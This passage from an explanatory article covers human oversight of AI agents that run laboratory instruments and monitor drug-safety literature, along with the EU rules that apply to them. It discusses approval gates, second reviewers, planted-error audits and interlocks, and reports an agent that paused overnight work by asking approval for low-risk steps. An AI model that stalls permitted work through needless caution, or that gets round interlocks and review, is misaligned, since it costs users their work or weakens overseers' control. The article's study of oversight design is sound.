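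Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals in an eight-hour day and each takes 30 seconds, for a total of 100 minutes. The number of requests is below Emerson's daily target, but the rate, about four every ten minutes, is above the level that calls for action. Responding to alarms is part of a control-room operator's job, but a scientist has to fit approvals around other work. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, perhaps 10 requests would remain. The scientist could spend three minutes on each and still save 70 minutes a day.

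The definition of an alarm is also useful for agents that monitor information sources. An interesting new paper usually requires no immediate action, so it belongs in a digest. An agent that sends it as an urgent alert uses up attention the reader will need for a retraction. When precision is low, most alerts are false, and they waste even more of the reader's attention.

### What waiting costs

Asking for approval can delay work when nobody is there to answer. The overnight pauses in the QuEra laser trial happened because the agent asked for confirmation even for steps it assessed as only slightly risky. According to noze, the team believed that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

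Even rare approval requests can waste most of a night. If an agent would issue 200 commands overnight and each has a 1% chance of requiring approval, the chance of finishing without a pause is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, the agent completes about 86 commands before it stops or finishes, so more than half of the planned work is lost.

A laboratory can compare this loss with the damage that a request might prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *W* the cost of waiting. Asking is worthwhile if

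*pcL* > *W*.

Suppose that one action in 200 is wrong, a wrong action costs $300,000 and a lost night costs $1,000. A perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of $1,500 per request, which is more than the cost of a lost night. A reviewer who caught only 34% of the errors, as the dermatologists did, would prevent an average loss of $510, so asking for review would cost more than it saved.

The agent still shouldn't go ahead alone, because its average loss would then be $1,500 per action. The laboratory can reduce *L* with an interlock, increase *c* by giving the reviewer better evidence, or reduce *W* by scheduling risky steps for the daytime. The agent can also continue with other permitted work while a request waits. An unanswered request should expire as a refusal. If a wrong action could injure someone, the laboratory should not make this calculation in money.

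QuEra's preference makes sense for a test system on which losing a night mainly delayed development, but less so when a sample will decay by morning, because waiting can then ruin the experiment just as a bad command can.

### Four ways to use limited attention

The table extends the example of 200 requests a day. The times are assumptions chosen for comparison.

| Arrangement | Human time per day | What it adds | Main weakness |
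|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every command | 200 × 30 seconds = 100 minutes | A person sees every command | Approval fatigue |
| Approve by consequence | 10 × 3 minutes = 30 minutes | Time to examine serious actions | Wrongly classified actions pass unseen |
| Approve plans | 5 × 10 minutes = 50 minutes | A view of the whole sequence | One mistake can release many bad commands |
| Second review of serious actions | Another 30 minutes | A chance to catch the first reviewer's misses | Both reviewers may be misled in the same way |
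| Planted errors | About 3 minutes for one a day | A measured catch rate | Covers only the kinds of error planted |

*Approval by consequence* is the best starting point for an instrument agent, because ordinary checks can handle the other 190 commands. An engineer should assign each command's class in advance, since an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge its consequences. The classes should also cover accumulated effects, for example by requiring approval when a sample's total radiation dose reaches a set level.

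*Batch approval* of a plan lets the reviewer see how steps interact, such as the agent moving the detector arm in before it moves the stage. It also lets the agent work overnight, because the person approves the plan before going home. But a good experiment changes as results arrive. An agent with approval for only an exact list of commands will stop at the first surprise, while approving only a goal permits almost anything. Approving limits for a whole campaign, as in Liu and colleagues' system, falls between these two options.

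An independent second review is useful only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose that half of an agent's errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 92% of them, while the other half look well supported and each reviewer catches 35%. One reviewer catches about 64% of all errors. If every error were equally hard to catch, two reviewers would catch 87%, but here they catch 79%, because both tend to miss the errors that look well supported. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original paper or the raw instrument readings, and reach a conclusion before seeing the agent's. For a monitoring agent, this is practical for the few claims a group plans to act on. A second language model may share the agent's mistakes, as noted earlier, and can also defer too much to a tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this problem in models that audit code.

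*Planted errors* test the reviewer much as seeded items test a monitoring agent. The software occasionally inserts a wrong command or a false claim into the reviewer's queue, records whether the reviewer rejects it, and removes it before it can do harm. With one planted error each working day, a laboratory would have 20 results after about a month. If the reviewer caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. A sample of this size can reveal that a review step does not work, but it is too small to rank two good reviewers.

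Planted errors need to resemble the mistakes that people miss. A stage position of 4,000 mm is a poor test because the range check would reject it. Better tests are a position that is within range but on the wrong sample, or a real citation that does not support the sentence beside it. Reviewers who expect a planted error every day may also read more carefully, so the catch rate measured during the planting may not hold after it stops.

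## Laws, standards and official guidance

The law determines who is responsible when a technician is injured or a side effect goes unreported, mostly without mentioning language models. It places duties on employers, manufacturers and companies that hold a medicine's licence. Those duties stay the same when an agent does the work, however many of its commands the laboratory requires a person to approve. The table covers mainly the European Union, which revised several of its rules in 2026.

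| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace-safety law | Binding | Employers |
| Machinery Directive | Binding until January 19, 2027 | Manufacturers of machines |
| Machinery Regulation | Mostly applies from January 20, 2027 | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk systems |
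| Drug-safety law | Binding | Companies that hold a medicine's licence |
| Annex 22 on AI in medicines manufacturing | Draft, with publication planned for early 2027 | Medicine manufacturers |
| Guidance on AI in drug-safety monitoring | Draft expected in spring 2027 | Drug companies and regulators |
| IEC 61508 and robot-safety standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Designers and integrators of equipment |
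| Guidance on AI in industrial control | Voluntary | Operators of critical infrastructure |

### Machines that software can move

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that manufacturers placing machines on the EU market before January 20, 2027 must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive. From that day, only the Machinery Regulation applies. Manufacturers have no transitional period in which they can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers.

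The Regulation has new requirements for control systems that work with some autonomy and have "self-evolving" behaviour. The manufacturer must design them so that the machine cannot act outside its defined task and movement space and people can correct it at any time. A connection to a remote device must not create a hazard. Other requirements cover emergency stops, extreme temperatures, radiation and lasers. Nobody can predict every command a language model might send, so a manufacturer that expects agents to use its machine needs limits that work whatever the agent requests.

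An independent body must assess a machine before it is sold if a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function. The wording is unclear about whether a model still counts as self-evolving once its training has ended.

The exemption for research equipment is narrow. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists among the exclusions machinery specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. A vacuum apparatus built for a single experiment fits that description, but a commercial pipetting robot is not exempt merely because a university bought it. A self-driving laboratory meant to run for ten years is unlikely to count as temporary.

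A laboratory that substantially modifies a machine can also legally become its manufacturer, according to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It must then repeat the safety assessment and apply the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that the machine meets EU requirements. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. Connecting an agent to the manufacturer's own programming interface will usually not qualify if the interlocks keep working, but disabling a door interlock so that a robot can load samples at night probably would.

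### Functional safety and robots

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Engineers estimate how often a protection will be needed and how rarely it may fail, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means a chance of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

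Suppose an agent tries about once a year to open an X-ray shutter while someone is inside the enclosure, and the laboratory will accept one exposure in 500 years. The interlock can then fail in at most 1 of 500 attempts, which is in the SIL 2 range. If the agent tried every week, and each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, someone would be exposed about once every ten years. An interlock that was good enough for careful people may therefore be too weak for an agent, and the laboratory should repeat the calculation before it gives the agent control.

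For protections needed more often, IEC 61508 measures dangerous failures per hour. SIL 2 requires fewer than one per million hours. To show this by testing alone, a team would need three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years, by the 3/*p* rule. Engineers instead combine failure data for each component with strict methods for writing and reviewing software, but neither suits a language model. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The agent does not need a safety level if an independent interlock makes its worst command harmless.

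More specific standards cover the usual laboratory hazards. IEC 61010 requires electrical laboratory equipment to stay safe when any single part fails, so an oven needs overheating protection that works even if its thermostat does not. IEC 60825 requires the most powerful class of laser to have a key switch and a connector for an external interlock.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, divides the work on industrial robots between the robot's manufacturer and the *integrator*, who combines it with other equipment. The integrator has to assess the risks of the whole installation. If an agent writes new movements every day, nobody can assess each path in advance. The integrator can instead use the robot's safety controller to limit its speed, force and working space so that any permitted path is acceptable. A university group that puts a robotic arm between a centrifuge and a plate reader is doing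 the integrator's job, even if nobody there has that title.

Manufacturers often follow such standards because a machine that meets an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. No recognised standard for AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation, but the essential safety requirements still apply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

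Official advice on AI that controls equipment comes mainly from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes.

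CISA and its partners set out four principles, which are to understand AI's risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The risks they name include process models that drift over time and safety procedures that get bypassed. They also advise against using language models to make safety decisions.

The agencies wrote this advice for operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure, so it does not bind laboratories, and some of it suits them poorly. A control network is safest if data can leave it but no outside program can send anything in. That arrangement works for an agent that only analyses readings, but not for one that operates an instrument, because it has to send commands. The Berkeley microscope's two-server chain was a compromise that kept the control computer off the internet.

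### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act reserves most of its demanding duties for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Annex III does not list running a microscope or screening literature.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and narrowed the second route. According to its recitals, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for automation, user assistance or better performance does not have a safety function.

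In laboratories, this means an agent that moves a stage would normally not be a safety component, because it performs automation. Oddly, a second model that a manufacturer supplies to block dangerous movements could be one, even though it makes the equipment safer. A supplier also has a reason to describe a collision detector as "user assistance". The European Commission's draft guidelines likewise give intended purpose an important role, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the Commission took comments on them until July 23, 2026.

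The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which would have applied from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlaps between two sets of rules. The Commission has yet to adopt the legal act that will add requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation, so the August 2028 date may not apply to laboratory robots.

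The Act's research exemption covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A harness that physicists build to run their own experiments fits this description fairly well, even if it calls a commercial model. The company that sells the model still has duties under the Act, because it did not develop the model only for research. A manufacturer that sells the same agent to factories and hospitals could not use the exemption. A second exemption covers research on an AI system before it reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

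Organisations outside the exemption must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use an AI system, even when the system is not high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure that staff were AI-literate.

### Draft Annex 22 on making medicines

Medicine manufacturers have to follow *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), a set of quality rules that inspectors enforce. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, began consulting on PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a new part of these rules. It concerns AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

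The draft allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". An agent therefore could not decide whether a batch is fit for sale or choose the temperature of a sterilisation step. It could help with less critical work if a qualified person were responsible for checking its output.

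Setting a language model's randomness to zero would not get around this, because the draft excludes such models by name. Identical answers can also be wrong, as in the option-pricing trial, where the labels were consistent but often incorrect.

Models that the draft allows must perform at least as well as the process they replace, so the manufacturer must first measure how well people do the job. If inspectors find 98% of defective vials, a model would have to find 149 out of 149 in a test to support the same rate with 95% confidence. The draft requires adequate confidence but sets no figure. The test data must be separate from the training data, and after any change to the model or the process, the manufacturer must decide whether to test again. Even without the ban, a manufacturer using an agent built on a commercial model would have trouble meeting both conditions, because it usually cannot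 find out what data the model was trained on, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version.

If a manufacturer tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, PIC/S also requires the manufacturer to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

Human review can miss an AI tool's errors. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find the terms from its training data and rated every problem low or medium. Reviewers approved each rating because each seemed plausible. Someone noticed the error only after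 comparing several months of ratings by site. A planted error might have exposed the reviewers' weakness sooner, but only if it had looked equally plausible.

Annex 22 is not final. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, according to its notes of a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on language models and preferred rules based on risk. The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1. The workshop's page, *Good manufacturing practice*, shows that the agency was reconsidering the ban. The agency asked experts how reliably guardrails catch invented data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and oversight to be enough.

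According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting, the annex is to be published in early 2027. It was still a draft on November 4, when Bhandari's column appeared. Until it is final, manufacturers must follow the existing Annex 11, which requires them to validate computerised systems but does not specifically address AI. Makers of veterinary medicines have had directly binding GMP rules since July 16, 2026, with an annex on computerised systems and data integrity, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

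### Watching the literature for side effects

Searching journals for side effects falls under the law on *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. Annex 22 does not apply to an agent doing this work, because the annex concerns manufacturing. A company that holds a medicine's EU licence must report a suspected serious reaction within 15 days and a non-serious one from the EU within 90 days. Under EU guidelines, it should also search the literature at least once a week. In the United States, companies must review the scientific literature too, and report serious, unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days.

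No final EU guidance explains how an agent may help. The EMA is preparing a set of questions and answers and, according to its June notes (EMA, 2026), expects a public consultation on the draft in spring 2027. In a survey about what the document should cover, regulators and companies considered human oversight the most critical topic. Regulators may soon face the same questions as users, because the emerging uses of AI that EMA lists for Europe's medicines agencies include screening the literature for individual cases and monitoring it for new safety signals.

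Companies can use two voluntary sources of guidance. The EMA and the FDA published joint principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators and industry together to write guidance, has published a report on AI in pharmacovigilance. It recommends matching oversight to risk, testing systems on realistic data, disclosing where AI is used, protecting patients' privacy and making someone accountable for the result. The EMA regards the report as an important foundation for future guidance. Neither document sets a minimum recall, so each company has to choose its own and be ready to justify it.

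### Who answers for a microscope run by an agent

If a university lets an agent run its electron microscope overnight for research, the AI Act's research exemption probably covers the agent, but no similar exemption removes the university's duties as an employer. EU law requires it to assess the risks to staff, provide safe equipment, keep the safeguards working and train the people who use them. It must also respect exposure limits for lasers, and national rules on ionising radiation may require a permit. These duties still apply when a model sends the commands, so the university could not use that as a defence if the microscope's stage injured a technician.

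The microscope's manufacturer is responsible for the machine as sold, including its interlocks. If the university's engineers disabled an interlock, responsibility shifts towards the university. The model's supplier may also be liable if a defect in its software causes an injury. The EU's new rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. They do not cover damage to property used only for work. If the agent ruins a $300,000 detector and hurts nobody, the university will have to rely on its contracts and insurance to cover the loss.

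No general EU rule requires this university to use an approval gate, a digital twin or a complete log of commands. But if its own risk assessment shows that an approval gate is the only adequate protection against a particular hazard, the university has to provide one. Safety law mostly does not cover damage to samples or false scientific results, so checks against them are a matter of good practice.

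But if a drug manufacturer uses the same microscope to decide whether a batch can be sold, the work is subject to good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. The agent could not make that decision if Annex 22 were adopted as drafted.

### Who answers for a drug company's literature monitor

When a drug company uses an agent to search for side effects, the company remains responsible even if a contractor runs the agent and another firm supplies the model. It must also have a qualified person based in the EU who is responsible for its drug-safety system. EMA says that companies are ultimately responsible for compliance when they use AI more generally.

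A missed article lowers the agent's recall and can also make the company report a case late. The 15 days start when the company, or a contractor working for it, learns of a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Regulators wrote that rule with human readers in mind, and it is unclear whether an agent's reading counts. Suppose the agent fetches a case report on March 1 and wrongly rejects it, and an employee finds it during an audit on March 20. If the agent's reading counts, the deadline passed on March 16. The company should plan as if it counts until the new guidance settles the question.

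| Check | University microscope | Drug company's literature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Required for risks to staff | Required for systems critical to drug safety |
| Working interlocks | Required where the hazard calls for them | Not relevant |
| Trained staff | Required | Required, with a qualified person in charge |
| Regular searches | Not relevant | Expected at least weekly |
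| Records | Required for some hazards, such as radiation | Required for searches, decisions and reports |
| Human approval | Advisable for serious actions, unless the risk assessment makes it necessary | Advisable before dismissing a possible case, with no rule specific to AI yet |
| Seeded items and random audits | Advisable | Advisable, and useful as proof that the system works |

Inspectors can ask a drug company to show how it searched for articles and why it rejected one. If its agent stored only the final list of alerts, the company could not answer, even if every rejection had been correct.
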